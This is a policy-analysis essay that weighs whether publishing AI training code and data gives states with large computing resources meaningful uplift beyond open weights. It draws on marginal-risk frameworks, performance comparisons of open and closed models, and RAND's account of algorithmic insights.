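# Does publishing AI training code and data add risk beyond publishing weights? The case of states with large computing resources

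## What is released with a model, and how added risk is measured

Developers train a large AI model by feeding text, images and other data through a network and repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until it does its tasks well. They can then keep everything private, publish the weights, or publish the weights with the training code and data. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run or adapt the model. Repeating the training run takes far more computing power, which only large companies, some well-funded start-ups and a number of governments can afford. The code and data are therefore fully usable mostly by organisations of this size, some of which work for states.

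In February 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Department of Commerce, requested public comments for a report that President Biden had ordered the previous October. In question 2a of the request, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, the agency asked what risks come with widely available weights. It also asked how those risks change, "if at all", when the training data is available too, or the source code for pretraining (the long first stage of training), fine-tuning (shorter further training on chosen examples) or deployment. The document's stated focus is the wide availability of weights. It defines data and code in one sentence, as "other components" that a developer may or may not publish.

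### The components and what they are good for

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) has the fullest inventory of those components and describes what each one lets its holder do. The table condenses that list and adds a rough idea of the computing power involved.

| Component | What it is | What the holder can do with it | Computing power needed |
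|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | The design of the network: its layers and how they connect | Learn how to train similar models; with the weights, run this one | None to read it |
| Model weights | The numbers the model learned in training | Run or fine-tune the model, given the architecture | One chip for a small model, a dozen or more for a very large one |
| Inference code | The program that runs the trained model | Produce outputs, and see how the developer runs the model efficiently | The same as for running the model |
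| Training code | The programs that prepare data and adjust the weights | Train the model from start to finish, given data | A full training run |
| Training data | The text, images, tasks and feedback the model learns from | Study what went in; with the training code, train the model | Storage to study it, a full training run to use it |
| Settings (hyperparameters) | Choices such as the number of layers | Skip the search for good values | Lowers the cost of a run |
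| Intermediate checkpoints | Copies of the weights saved during training | Run or fine-tune partly trained versions | The same as for the weights |

Inference code matters least of these items. Seger and colleagues point out that other developers can easily write their own, or have a language model write it, and that the new code need not match the original.

Training a large model takes far more computing than running one. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) prices the hardware needed to run Llama 3.1 405B, a very large open-weight model from Meta. The model needs at least 8 of Nvidia's H100 processors at reduced numerical precision, and 12 at the original precision with the longest inputs it accepts. The processors alone cost roughly $200,000 to $300,000, which most individuals can't afford but a government easily can. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*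 (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) reports that training Meta's earlier Llama 2 series took 3.3 million processor-hours on Nvidia's older A100, or about $6 million at the cloud prices of the time. Eight A100s would have needed 47 years. The computing to train Google's Gemini cost far more, $191 million by one estimate in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a survey of the science by a large international panel of experts.

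Seger and colleagues note that when a developer publishes the training code but withholds the weights, as Meta tried to do with its first LLaMA model before the weights leaked, anyone with the computing power and suitable data could train the model themselves. The resulting weights would be different, but the model might perform just as well or better. For the most capable models, though, Seger and colleagues thought that only large technology companies, state-level actors and well-funded start-ups could realistically do this. They put the computing cost of such a model at $10 million to $100 million in 2023, and expected it to rise to billions. The cost of matching an older model, by contrast, falls over time. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and by September 2022 an equally powerful model was theoretically available for $450,000. More actors can therefore use a given piece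 of training code as time passes, though by then the model it produces is no longer among the most capable.

A state that already has the weights has little reason to train the same model again, but it might use the code to help train a different and better one. Finding good training settings normally takes many trial runs, each of which uses computing power. A state that has the developer's optimised settings can skip this search and get a better model with the same computing power. The data-processing code shows how to turn raw material into something a network can learn from. Even the instructions for the people whose ratings of a model's answers are used in training show how to collect good feedback efficiently.

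Even a complete release leaves out tacit knowledge, meaning what certain researchers and engineers in the laboratories know and have not written down. Seger and colleagues list it in the inventory and describe it as often very helpful and sometimes necessary for training advanced models.

### Open-weight and fully open

Most models that the press calls "open source" come without training code or data. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, replaced the choice between open and closed with six levels of access. At the first, fully closed level, nobody outside the developer can use the system. The next four are staged release to growing groups of users, access through an application that the developer hosts, access through a programming interface, and downloadable access. At the sixth, fully open level, every component is available to everyone. The main difference between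 the last two levels is that the developer of a downloadable model withholds components such as the training dataset. Open-weight models belong to the downloadable level. Fully open models include GPT-J and GPT-Neo, from the volunteer collective EleutherAI, which also published its training dataset, the Pile.

Solaiman also sorted the components by use. Training data went mainly under risk analysis, because outsiders need it to find out what a model has learned. Training code, configuration settings and the measurements logged during training went under replication. Solaiman saw a high risk of misuse in these components, since others can adapt them for harmful purposes. Solaiman acknowledged that the sorting is loose, because nobody can replicate the same model without its original data, even with every replication component. A developer who publishes data for scrutiny is therefore also publishing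 something needed for replication.

The Open Source Initiative, which has long maintained the definition of open source software, published its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. InfoQ (2024) summarised the three required elements as the complete code for processing data and training, the parameters (including intermediate training states), and detailed information about the data. The definition does not require the data itself, so a model can meet it without being fully open. BigDATAwire's *OSI Open AI Definition Stops Short of Requiring Open Data* (2024) treated this omission as a gap to fill later. The information about the data must be enough for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system" from the same or similar data. A foreign laboratory with plenty of processors would want almost exactly the materials the definition requires.

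The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers of most publicly released models withhold the training code and datasets, and that Meta's Llama releases include inference code only. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written for the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, says the same of most frontier releases.

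### Marginal risk

To say that a release adds risk, one has to say what it adds risk to. In the report that followed its consultation, NTIA defined marginal risks as the additional risks that widely available weights introduce, compared with closed models or with other technologies. It set three conditions:

1. The risk must be greater for models with widely available weights than for comparable closed ones.
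2. It must be greater than the risk from technology outside the class of large general-purpose models, such as a search engine or a much smaller AI model.
3. It must come from future releases, over and above the weights that developers have already published, because nobody can take those back.

NTIA acknowledged that risks meeting all three conditions are hard to assess. Researchers mostly study models that are already released, so the evidence that would justify withholding a model may arrive only after its release. The agency also warned against treating the test as permission to publish, because the existence of one unsafe model does not make it wise to publish another.

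None of the conditions compares a model published with its code and data against the same model published as weights alone, so NTIA's test fits only the first half of its own question 2a. The idea of marginal risk can still cover the second half. Kapoor and colleagues, whose paper did much to establish the idea, allow baselines other than the status quo, including hypothetical ones, and give the example of comparing open release with access through a programming interface. For the second half of 2a, the right baseline is an open-weight release of the same model.

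That choice excludes any risk that comes from the weights alone. Users of an open-weight model can strip out its safeguards, run it unmonitored and keep it forever, all without the training code or data. The same is true of the clearest harm that Kapoor and colleagues found, the use of open image models to make sexual images of real people without their consent. The remaining risks are mainly that the code and data help with training other models, and that the dataset itself contains something hazardous.

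Kapoor and colleagues divide the assessment of any misuse into six steps. The analyst identifies the threat, including the actors and their resources, then describes the risk that exists without open models and the defences that exist without them. The analyst then presents the evidence for marginal risk, assesses how easily society could defend against the new part of the risk, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies against these steps and found six incomplete. In their view, this did not make the studies wrong, but it meant that the studies could not show an increase in risk by themselves. Arguments about states skip the first step more often than any other. This step matters because a hacker and a ministry with a data centre have different resources, so a release can matter a lot to one and not at all to the other.

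The framework has limits, which its inventors acknowledge. It does not weigh benefits against risks, cannot deal with dangers nobody has thought of, and covers only intentional misuse. Much of the worry about states is that a rival will become stronger in AI generally, which the six steps were not designed to assess. It is easier to estimate the *uplift* (what the release lets the state do, or do sooner) and leave open how much harm follows.

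Another objection to marginal risk is that it looks at one release at a time. The *International AI Safety Report* calls this the "boiling frog" problem. If each new model is only slightly riskier than the last, each one passes, but the total risk can still climb to a level that nobody would have accepted in one step. The report's remedy is to set a tolerable level of risk first and measure against that. Tse and colleagues also want developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend has shifted the point at which release is acceptable. The objection seems at least as relevant to releases of code as to releases of weights. A single published training method may save a foreign laboratory a few weeks. Fifty of them, from a dozen developers over two years, might save it much more, but assessing each release separately would miss the combined effect.

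### When publication helps an adversary

In 2019, before any of these frameworks existed, researchers argued over GPT-2, a much smaller text generator. OpenAI held back the larger versions and released them in stages, out of concern about misuse. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that holding back was futile. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) starts from this dispute and develops a general account of when publishing research helps attackers and when it helps defenders. The part about attackers applies to states with little change.

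How much a publication helps an attacker depends on two considerations. The first is whether the attacker would have had the knowledge anyway, by discovering it independently or getting it from other attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe call this counterfactual possession, and the likelier it is, the less the publication matters. The second is whether the attacker can absorb and apply what is published. That depends on whether its people read and understand the research, and on how much else they need before it works. Some publications contain everything required, but others take a large investment in equipment and further knowledge to use.

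Publication most affects actors of intermediate capability, because weak actors cannot use the knowledge and strong ones would have found it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this middle range a "Goldilocks zone". The range shifts with the kind of knowledge. A deep scientific insight helps highly capable actors who could not quite have reached it alone. Weights help actors who cannot afford the training. They argue that code helps mainly less capable actors, because strong ones can write it themselves from the scientific paper.

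This is compatible with Seger and colleagues' claim that training code is of use only to the biggest players, because the two claims are about different kinds of capability. Seger and colleagues mean money and processors, while Shevlane and Dafoe mean mainly skill. A state that has plenty of money and processors but lacks skill would clearly benefit from published code. Shevlane and Dafoe's argument also assumes that the developer has published a paper. If there is no paper, or only a vague one, even a strong team has much less to reconstruct the code from, so publishing the code helps it more.

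They were cautious about state actors in particular. States running disinformation campaigns might well employ people who could do the research themselves, so they would be the hardest actors to affect by withholding anything. But many more groups can rebuild code from a paper than can come up with the original idea, so exactly what the developer discloses matters.

Researchers often defend a publication by saying that someone else will soon publish the same thing, or that the existing literature already contains most of it. Shevlane and Dafoe would exclude both arguments from the decision and have researchers ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. NTIA's third condition instead requires subtracting everything already released. Both approaches are reasonable for their own purpose. Someone estimating what one release does for one state has to subtract what that state can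 already download, but someone setting a rule for all developers should not, because the rule also governs the other releases that developers cite to justify their own.

### Four questions to ask of a state

Put together, this work yields four questions about any state and any piece of code or data.

The risk added by publishing training code depends partly on whether a state has the compute to use it. A state that cannot pay for and power a large training run can read the code for one but cannot carry it out. It may still use a smaller part of the release, such as code for fine-tuning, so the risk from that part has to be assessed separately.

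Counterfactual possession can be applied to a single item, such as a data-filtering program or a set of settings, by asking whether the actor lacks it. Tse and colleagues define their top tier of "well-resourced actors" as having expertise, proprietary data and computing resources comparable to those of a developer's own team. An actor who fully fits that description probably has working training code already. The harder cases are actors who fit it only partly, because they have the processors but not the experienced staff, or have both but lack good data.

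Added risk depends partly on whether a state can use what is released. Training code written for one company's processors and internal software may not run elsewhere without a lot of work. Solaiman and colleagues note that code is largely unrunnable outside an organisation if it depends on libraries available only inside it. Publishing the code also does not transfer tacit knowledge, such as why a setting has a particular value.

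A state with money and competent engineers will get most things eventually, so uplift is better measured in months saved than as a yes or no. Suppose its engineers would need nine months to build a data pipeline but can adapt a published one in three. The release saves them six months, however much work it took the developer. If they could have adapted a nearly identical pipeline from an earlier release in four months, the new release saves them only one. Published methods that make training more efficient can also save computing power. For example, if a method halves the computation in a run, the same data centre can finish in half the time or train a larger model in the original time.

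## The view that weights matter and code and data add little

Measured in months, the uplift from training code and data may be close to zero for every state. People imply this view more often than they state it. Rules that cover only weights imply it. So does NTIA's test, to some extent, despite the agency's own question 2a. Shevlane and Dafoe stated one part of the view openly when they argued that strong actors can write the code themselves from a scientific paper. In full, the argument has four premises:

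1. A state without large amounts of computing power cannot carry out a training run, so training code is useless to it.
2. A state with enough computing power can download weights close to the best available and skip the training.
3. A state that trains large models anyway already employs people who can write the code.
4. The recipes that developers publish in full produce worse models than the ones a state can download.

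If the first three premises are true, no state needs the code. If the fourth is also true, even a state that somehow lacked its own code would do better to download a model than to follow a published recipe.

### Downloading instead of training

In September 2026 the Institute of Foundation Models (IFM) in Abu Dhabi launched K2 Horizon, a family of six models with public weights, code and training data. Its parent university, MBZUAI (2026), called this the largest fully open release in the history of AI. IFM's K2 Team describes the models in a technical report, *K2-Horizon* (2026). The published training data comes to 21.6 terabytes, which fits on a few ordinary hard disks, so almost anyone can store it. Very few can repeat the training, because it takes so much computing power. The largest model was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), which by the usual rule of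 thumb took about 2 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. A server with eight H100 processors would need some 20 years to do that many.

The later stages of training need much less computation. After pretraining and a shorter middle stage, the K2 Team fine-tuned the largest model on 330 billion tokens, about 2% of the number it had already been trained on. That stage and the reinforcement learning before it together took 13.3 days. A government with a modest data centre could run the same programs on a downloaded model. So the first premise is true of pretraining code but not of the code for adapting a finished model, and a state that relies on downloaded models would want the adaptation code.

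The Chinese start-up Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), almost twice as many as DeepSeek-V4 (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). In Moonshot's own tests, it beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of 35 benchmarks and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. It came within three points of Fable 5 on an index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, at about a fifth of the cost (Cross, 2026, *Moonshot AI Kimi K3 Scores 57 on Intelligence Index*). Moonshot published the weights of a stronger version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in early November.

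In December 2026 the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka measured how long open-weight models lag behind closed ones. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* explains that Raschka counted back from the day each model's weights became public to the general release of a closed model that had scored as high or higher on a single fixed version of Artificial Analysis's Progress Index. The lag was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3, 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 175 for Amazon's Ergo. Most models lagged by two to six months. On 3 December the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 on the index and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337.

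Other measurements give similar figures. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, got 4.4 months from data on the length of tasks models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

These numbers probably overstate how well open-weight models perform, because developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to tests whose questions are public. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. When Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its Intelligence Index in October 2026 so that 60% of it rests on private questions or withheld answers, the gap between the best closed and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. Raschka's method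 also leaves out any closed models that the leading laboratories have not yet put on general release.

Even by the less favorable figures, a state with enough hardware can have a model less than a year behind the best public ones without training one. The hardware needed is considerable, since Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes and the setup Mozilla lists for serving it uses 64 or more processors. But the expense would be small for a government that could train its own model.

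### How far published recipes trail

The evidence also supports the fourth premise. The table compares closed, open-weight and fully open models on the rebuilt index, which combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge. The closed models' scores date from the October launch. The other scores use a slightly revised version of the index and come from *オープンウェイトモデルの比較*, Artificial Analysis' running comparison of open-weight models, so a difference of a point or two means little.

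| Model | Developer | What is public | Parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | Neither weights nor recipe | Undisclosed | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Neither weights nor recipe | Undisclosed | 57 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | Neither weights nor recipe | Undisclosed | 50 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | Weights | 2.8 trillion | 46 |
| Tencent Hy4 | Tencent | Weights | 774 billion | 35 |
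| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | Weights | 552 billion | 33 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | Alibaba | Weights | 27 billion | 20 |
| K2 Horizon 375B | IFM | Weights, code and data | 375 billion | 18 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Nvidia | Weights, and much of the data behind the Nemotron family | 120 billion | 14 |

A state that followed the K2 Horizon recipe exactly would need months and a great deal of electricity to train a model that scores 18, when it could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores 46. Kimi K3.1 Pro has more than seven times as many parameters, but size explains only part of the difference. Qwen3.8 27B scores slightly higher than K2 Horizon with a fourteenth of the parameters, so Alibaba evidently has better data or better methods, which it has not published in full.

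The other well-known fully open models are older and smaller. *Olmo 3*, from the American non-profit institute Ai2, came out in November 2025, and its largest version has 32 billion parameters. The Swiss AI Initiative's Apertus has 70 billion. The European Open Source AI Index lists both among the most open models. Marin, a project that began at Stanford and is developed in public, also belongs to this group. In December 2025 IFM described its earlier model, *K2-V2* (2025), as the strongest fully open one and reported that it approached Qwen3-235B, whose weights Alibaba had published in April. So the best public recipe was then more than half a year behind the open-weight models, which were themselves behind the closed ones.

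Nvidia is a partial exception. Artificial Analysis (2025) rated its Nemotron models highly for openness because the company publishes large datasets and detailed reports with them. The larger Nemotron 3 Ultra still equals or trails K2 Horizon on every test for which IFM gives both scores.

IFM's recipe looks better in IFM's own comparison. MiniMax-M3, a Chinese open-weight model, is about the same size as K2 Horizon and uses the same number of parameters for each token. K2 Horizon beats it on 10 of the 18 tests that compare the two on IFM's *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8* page. K2 Horizon does well at using software tools and working in a terminal, but badly at expert-level science. On CritPt, a test of research physics, it scores 8.6%, against 20.9% for GLM 5.2, another Chinese open-weight model. IFM chose these tests, so the independent index is stronger evidence. Still, the published recipe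 seems roughly level with what a competent second-rank developer was using a few months earlier.

The problem with using any of this to argue that publication is harmless is that published recipes trail the best models because the companies with the best models do not publish theirs. Mozilla counted 16 notable open releases up to the start of September 2026, none of which included the information about data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. K2 Horizon's low score shows that IFM's release added little for a state with plenty of hardware. It is almost no evidence of what would happen if Moonshot published the code and data behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the most important case is a developer of that rank deciding what to release. When the baseline is an open-weight release of the same model, the fourth premise no longer applies.

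### Engineers who could write the code anyway

A South Korean model gives some support to the third premise, that a state able to train at scale already has the people to do it. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 250-billion-parameter model built as a "sovereign" AI, meaning one under national control. Its developers wrote their own system for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempt, and the training code adjusts the weights to favour what scored well. They used this or similar methods to train twelve specialist models, which they then combined into one. The report appeared in July 2026, before IFM published a comparable system.

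Two months earlier, Lambert (2026) had written in *How open model ecosystems compound* that "no truly open recipe exists" for large-scale reinforcement learning of mixture-of-experts models. In these models, much of the network consists of small sub-networks called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. K2 Horizon's largest model has 192 experts in most of its layers and uses eight at a time, plus one that always runs, so each token uses only 23 billion of the model's 375 billion parameters. Almost all the leading open-weight models have this design because it takes less computation to run. A state that downloads one and wants to improve it by reinforcement learning therefore needs programs that can handle the design across many machines.

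Lambert attributes the missing recipe to commercial incentives. Companies develop open-source tools into better internal versions, which they keep or sell, and the public tools fall behind. This is some evidence against the view that code adds little, because companies would have less to gain from keeping their programs private if any well-funded team could easily write similar ones. But the gap may exist only because nobody had bothered to tidy up working code for release, which is tedious and brings in no money.

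K2 Horizon has since filled at least part of the gap. Its release includes the reinforcement-learning system, RL360, and a description of how the K2 Team used it. The team trained five copies of the model, one each for web search, office work, the use of software tools, scientific reasoning, and following instructions while admitting ignorance when appropriate. They then merged the copies' weights, which took a few minutes. Compared with the model before reinforcement learning, the merged model's score rose from 45% to 59% on a test of professional tasks, from 59% to 68% on a test of difficult web searches, and from 11% to 19.5% on a test of banking customer service, though the specialist copy had reached 24% on the last of these. The whole stage took under five days, which probably doesn't count as large-scale by the standards of the leading laboratories, but the code runs on a large mixture-of-experts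 model and anyone can download it.

The K2 Team had the skill to write all this, but it also leaned heavily on what others had published. It copied the depth, width and attention layout of three of its models from Qwen3, used DeepSeek's design for the experts, and took both of its merging techniques from 2026 papers. Some of its reinforcement-learning tasks came from Nvidia and Ai2. Published methods were therefore still useful to IFM, and having capable engineers probably made it easier to pick out the best ones. Lambert argues that closed laboratories can read the Chinese reports too, but gain less from them because they are usually some months ahead. The benefit depends on whether the reader is behind the publisher, and most states are behind most leading developers.

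In the sceptics' favour, code may not contain the most valuable ingredient. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories could pull ahead by running reinforcement learning directly on feedback from their users. A state that obtained the code for this would still need millions of users doing demanding work.

### One model or a way of making models

Weights come from one training run and reflect what the developer included and left out, such as the cyberattack material that Moonshot kept out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data. Someone who has the weights can fine-tune the model but cannot easily change its architecture. When the Solar team moved to a new architecture, it could reuse only the weights that fit, which made up about 2.3% of the new model's parameters. Its methods for choosing and ordering data carried over much better, and the team recommends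 them to anyone building a model for another neglected language.

Developers with more hardware can also scale up a training recipe. The K2 Team trained four models, from 3.7 billion to 36 billion parameters, on the same 22 trillion tokens. It adjusted the settings for each size by a common rule, and the four models improved along almost identical curves once the team corrected for scale. A state with a large data centre can test the rule cheaply on small models and predict how a much bigger run will go before paying for it. CNA's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* quotes IFM's founder, Eric Xing, describing the release as "a reference point" for openness, but competitors can also use it as a reference.

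A training recipe that works at one model size does not always work at another, though, even within one family. When the K2 Team applied its reinforcement-learning recipe for mathematics to a late version of its smallest model, the model's answers became less varied and its performance fell. The team fixed this by alternating between mathematics and coding. It also found that, for its small models, training for coding worked better when it started from a copy already trained on mathematics. A laboratory using the recipe on a model ten times larger would presumably run into other problems that no report describes.

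Anyone who has a model's weights can use the model to make training data for other models, which is called distillation. The K2 Team wrote most of its fine-tuning tasks and worked examples this way, with two downloaded models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3. Distillation is a good argument for the weights-only view, because a state can already get some of what it might hope to find in Moonshot's training data by querying Moonshot's model. IFM similarly published the programs for producing its own later-stage data, since others can use them with suitable downloaded models to generate the data again.

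On balance, a state that wants to use AI now gains more from weights than from training code and data, but the reverse is true for a state that wants to build its own models for years. The argument that code and data add little therefore works only if no state wants to do this, or if every state that does already has everything it needs.

### When running a model costs more than training it

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gives a reason to think that weights are losing value. Developers had begun to improve results by letting a model work longer on each question, which moves spending from training to use. If training runs stop growing while the computing power used for each answer rises a hundredfold, anyone who obtains the weights saves only the cost of the training run and still has to pay for every answer. That training cost also falls about fourfold each year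 as methods and chips improve. Ord concludes that open-weight models would then become less useful and less dangerous.

Ord does not ask what this does to the value of methods, but the simplified formula in the paper's appendix can help:

total compute ≈ N × D + post-training + d × N × I

Here N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, d the number of questions users ask and I the number of tokens in each answer. For a model of GPT-4's class, Ord uses round figures of a trillion parameters, 10 trillion training tokens and a thousand tokens per answer. Pretraining then takes 10²⁵ units of compute, and running the model takes more than that after it has answered 10 billion questions.

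A state that puts such a model into its schools, hospitals and offices might ask it 100 billion questions. Answering them would take 10²⁶ units of computation, and published weights would save the state about 9% of the total computation for training and running the model. A method that halved the length of the answers without making them worse would save about 45%. Ord's argument therefore greatly raises the relative value of methods for this state. But a security service that asks 100 million questions needs only 10²³ units to run the model, so published weights save it about 99% of the total and a more efficient method saves almost nothing. The uses of AI by hostile states that worry people most may well be closer to the second case, though they could also involve very long answers to a few hard problems, which would take more computation.

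Some methods that save running costs are part of the training recipe. The K2 Team's 36-billion-parameter model nearly matches its 32-billion-parameter one while using a seventh as many parameters per token, because of choices made before training began. The team also trained small add-ons that make its models produce text up to 2.2 times faster. Anyone who downloads these models gets the savings without reading the training code. The code becomes valuable when a state wants the same savings in a different model, such as one trained on its own secret data.

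Ord also considers that developers might spend the extra computing power during training. They could let a model think for a long time, train a new model to give the same answers quickly, and repeat. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way. It started with random weights and played against itself for 40 days. By then the network alone could play at about the level of a human professional, and with search it was far better than any human. Weights would then be very valuable again, because they would hold the results of all that work. The method would be valuable too, since AlphaGo Zero needed no one else's weights or data to start. If something similar works for language models, a state with the code and enough processors could start the process itself and keep it running after the published model had gone out of date.

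## The view that know-how matters most to states that have compute

A state with the code and processors to train its own models would have less need for anyone else's. Some analysts therefore argue that a developer can give away more by revealing its methods than by publishing its weights. Weights provide the same model to everyone who can run them, while a training method is more useful to a state with more processors and can also improve later models.

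Suppose that a published method gets the same result with two-thirds of the computation, so that each processor does the work of 1.5. A state with 1,000 processors gains the equivalent of 500 more, and a state with 100,000 gains the equivalent of 50,000. The gain lasts until the state would have found the method itself, or until a better one replaces it. As a rough formula:

uplift ≈ C × (m − 1) × T

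C is the number of processors, m is how much more work each one does with the method, and T is the number of years by which the state gets the method early. If T is six months, the larger state gains 25,000 processor-years and the smaller one gains 250. The formula assumes that the processors are always training models and that the method works equally well at every scale, neither of which is quite true. It also treats one method at a time, but three methods that each give a factor of 1.5 and do not overlap give a factor of almost 3.4 together.

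The size of m depends on how efficiently the state already used its processors. In a large training run, processors often wait for data from one another. If a state's own programs keep its processors usefully busy for 20% of the time and a published program manages 40%, the state gets twice as much useful computation from the same processors. A state that already manages 40% gains nothing. The state that gains most is therefore one that has more processors than it knows how to use. It falls in Shevlane and Dafoe's middle range of capability but also has a data centre.

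### RAND's account of algorithmic insights

The fullest treatment comes from RAND, an American policy research organisation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) defines these insights as "novel techniques, methods, or design know-how" that make AI systems materially better, cheaper or easier to deploy. The definition covers working implementations as well as ideas, so it includes new training code. It excludes weights, computing power and raw datasets. It also excludes general knowledge that is already public, unless a developer has built that knowledge into a proprietary program. RAND's argument therefore applies to the programs that clean and select training data, but not to the data itself.

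The table's first two columns list RAND's three categories with some of its examples. The other two compare them with what a release contains.

| Category | Examples | What the weights already show | What training code and data would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and training-time | Network designs, optimisers (rules for adjusting the weights), number formats, ways of cleaning data | The network's design | The optimiser and its settings, the programs that spread a run over many machines, the data filters |
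| Post-training | Learning from human ratings, training on instructions with good answers, cheap forms of fine-tuning | How the finished model behaves | The tasks, the scoring programs, the order of stages |
| Inference and deployment | Compression, faster ways of serving many users at once, prompting techniques | How far the developer compressed the model | Very little |

An insight's value to an adversary depends partly on its transferability and shelf life. Transferability is how easily it can be applied to other model families, hardware and tasks. Shelf life is how long it gives an advantage before something better replaces it or somebody else discovers it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think some insights stay useful for weeks and others for years. In the formula above, a short shelf life limits T, and poor transferability brings m down towards 1.

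Size is one of four other properties that RAND lists as affecting how easily an insight leaks. A prompting trick takes a few sentences to explain, while a custom training pipeline can run to tens of thousands of lines of code. Other things being equal, larger insights are harder to steal, so a developer that publishes its pipeline releases the kind of know-how that a foreign intelligence service would have the most trouble getting. But some of the most valuable insights are compact. RAND's example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the network design behind nearly all large language models, which could leak through an overheard phone call. A developer that explains such an insight clearly in a paper has released it, even if it keeps its code private.

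The report's main contribution to the question of states is its contrast between obtaining a model's weights and obtaining a method. Someone with the weights can use the model immediately without doing any research, while a method gives what Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call a "generative advantage", because its holder can apply it to several generations of models and fit it to their own hardware. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the answers they prefer. An adversary who had learned of this method before OpenAI and DeepMind researchers described it publicly in 2017 would have had no model to deploy, but could have made every language model it trained afterwards more useful. RAND concludes that certain insights are, in some respects, more valuable strategically than any single model.

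A training recipe is valuable only to someone with enough computing power, data and engineering talent to carry it out. RAND adds that an adversary without these could still sell a stolen recipe to someone who has them, or use part of it to fix a particular weakness. If the recipe is published, the better-equipped buyer can download it instead of buying it. Post-training and inference methods need so few of these resources that small teams could use them to improve downloaded models, and RAND suggests that these methods may deserve particular attention for that reason. That concern applies to almost anyone, so it gives little reason to single out states with large data centres.

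The generative advantage is RAND's own reasoning, and I would not read its workshop as evidence for it. RAND held the workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 with 20 experts, ten in person and ten taking part separately, then conducted eight interviews and a literature search. Most of the experts worked in security; RAND lists one under AI research and one under AI safety. They judged which attacks on a laboratory's secrets were feasible and which protections would stop them. Nobody estimated what a stolen method would be worth, and RAND explicitly left that estimate out of its report.

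The report also takes no position on which insights developers should share. It says that whether wide diffusion is good or bad for society is highly contested, and that the answer may change as AI changes.

RAND gives one real example, the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its V3 and R1 models matched leading American models on several tests with roughly a tenth of the computing power and budget, at least partly because of better methods. This is good evidence that methods can substitute for processors, but weaker evidence about the effect of publication, because DeepSeek's own researchers developed many of the methods. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on the final training run of V3, not counting earlier research and experiments, while outside analysts put its total hardware spending at well over $500 million. Much of that hardware served other purposes, but the difference suggests that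 a successful run can take a lot of earlier work, and a state with the finished recipe could skip many of the failed experiments.

### Earlier arguments and what has happened since

Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, made a similar argument in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* (2024). Withers wrote that insights about architecture and training can have a more lasting effect than the weights themselves, because the weights of any given model matter less once developers release better ones. Withers gave the example of leading Chinese laboratories that had copied Llama's design and followed Meta's training methods, and whose own models then performed about as well as Meta's.

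The example supports the claim about know-how better than it supports any claim about code. Withers noted that publishing weights necessarily reveals the architecture, so the Chinese laboratories could get it from the weights. Meta described much of the training process in its papers but did not release the training code. These laboratories apparently managed without the code, though a less experienced team might not have.

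Withers also saw a possible benefit in letting adversaries have American models and architectures, because adversaries might come to depend on them and neglect their own research. Withers therefore suggested that the United States might encourage the spread of technology at or slightly above the Chinese level and discourage the spread of the most advanced technology. This works better for weights than for training code, because a state that learns to train its own models no longer depends on a supplier for each new one.

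*Situational Awareness*, an essay series published two months later, in June 2024, by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, is the best-known early statement of the view. Aschenbrenner argued that protecting algorithmic secrets was, at that time, arguably even more important than protecting weights, because the weights most worth stealing did not exist yet, while laboratories were already developing the methods that would produce them. He attributed the large number of companies with decent models to the fact that laboratories had published nearly everything until a couple of years earlier. Because the leading laboratories had since stopped, he expected a few American ones to pull far ahead, with a lead equivalent to ten or a hundred times the computing power, unless their secrets leaked to China.

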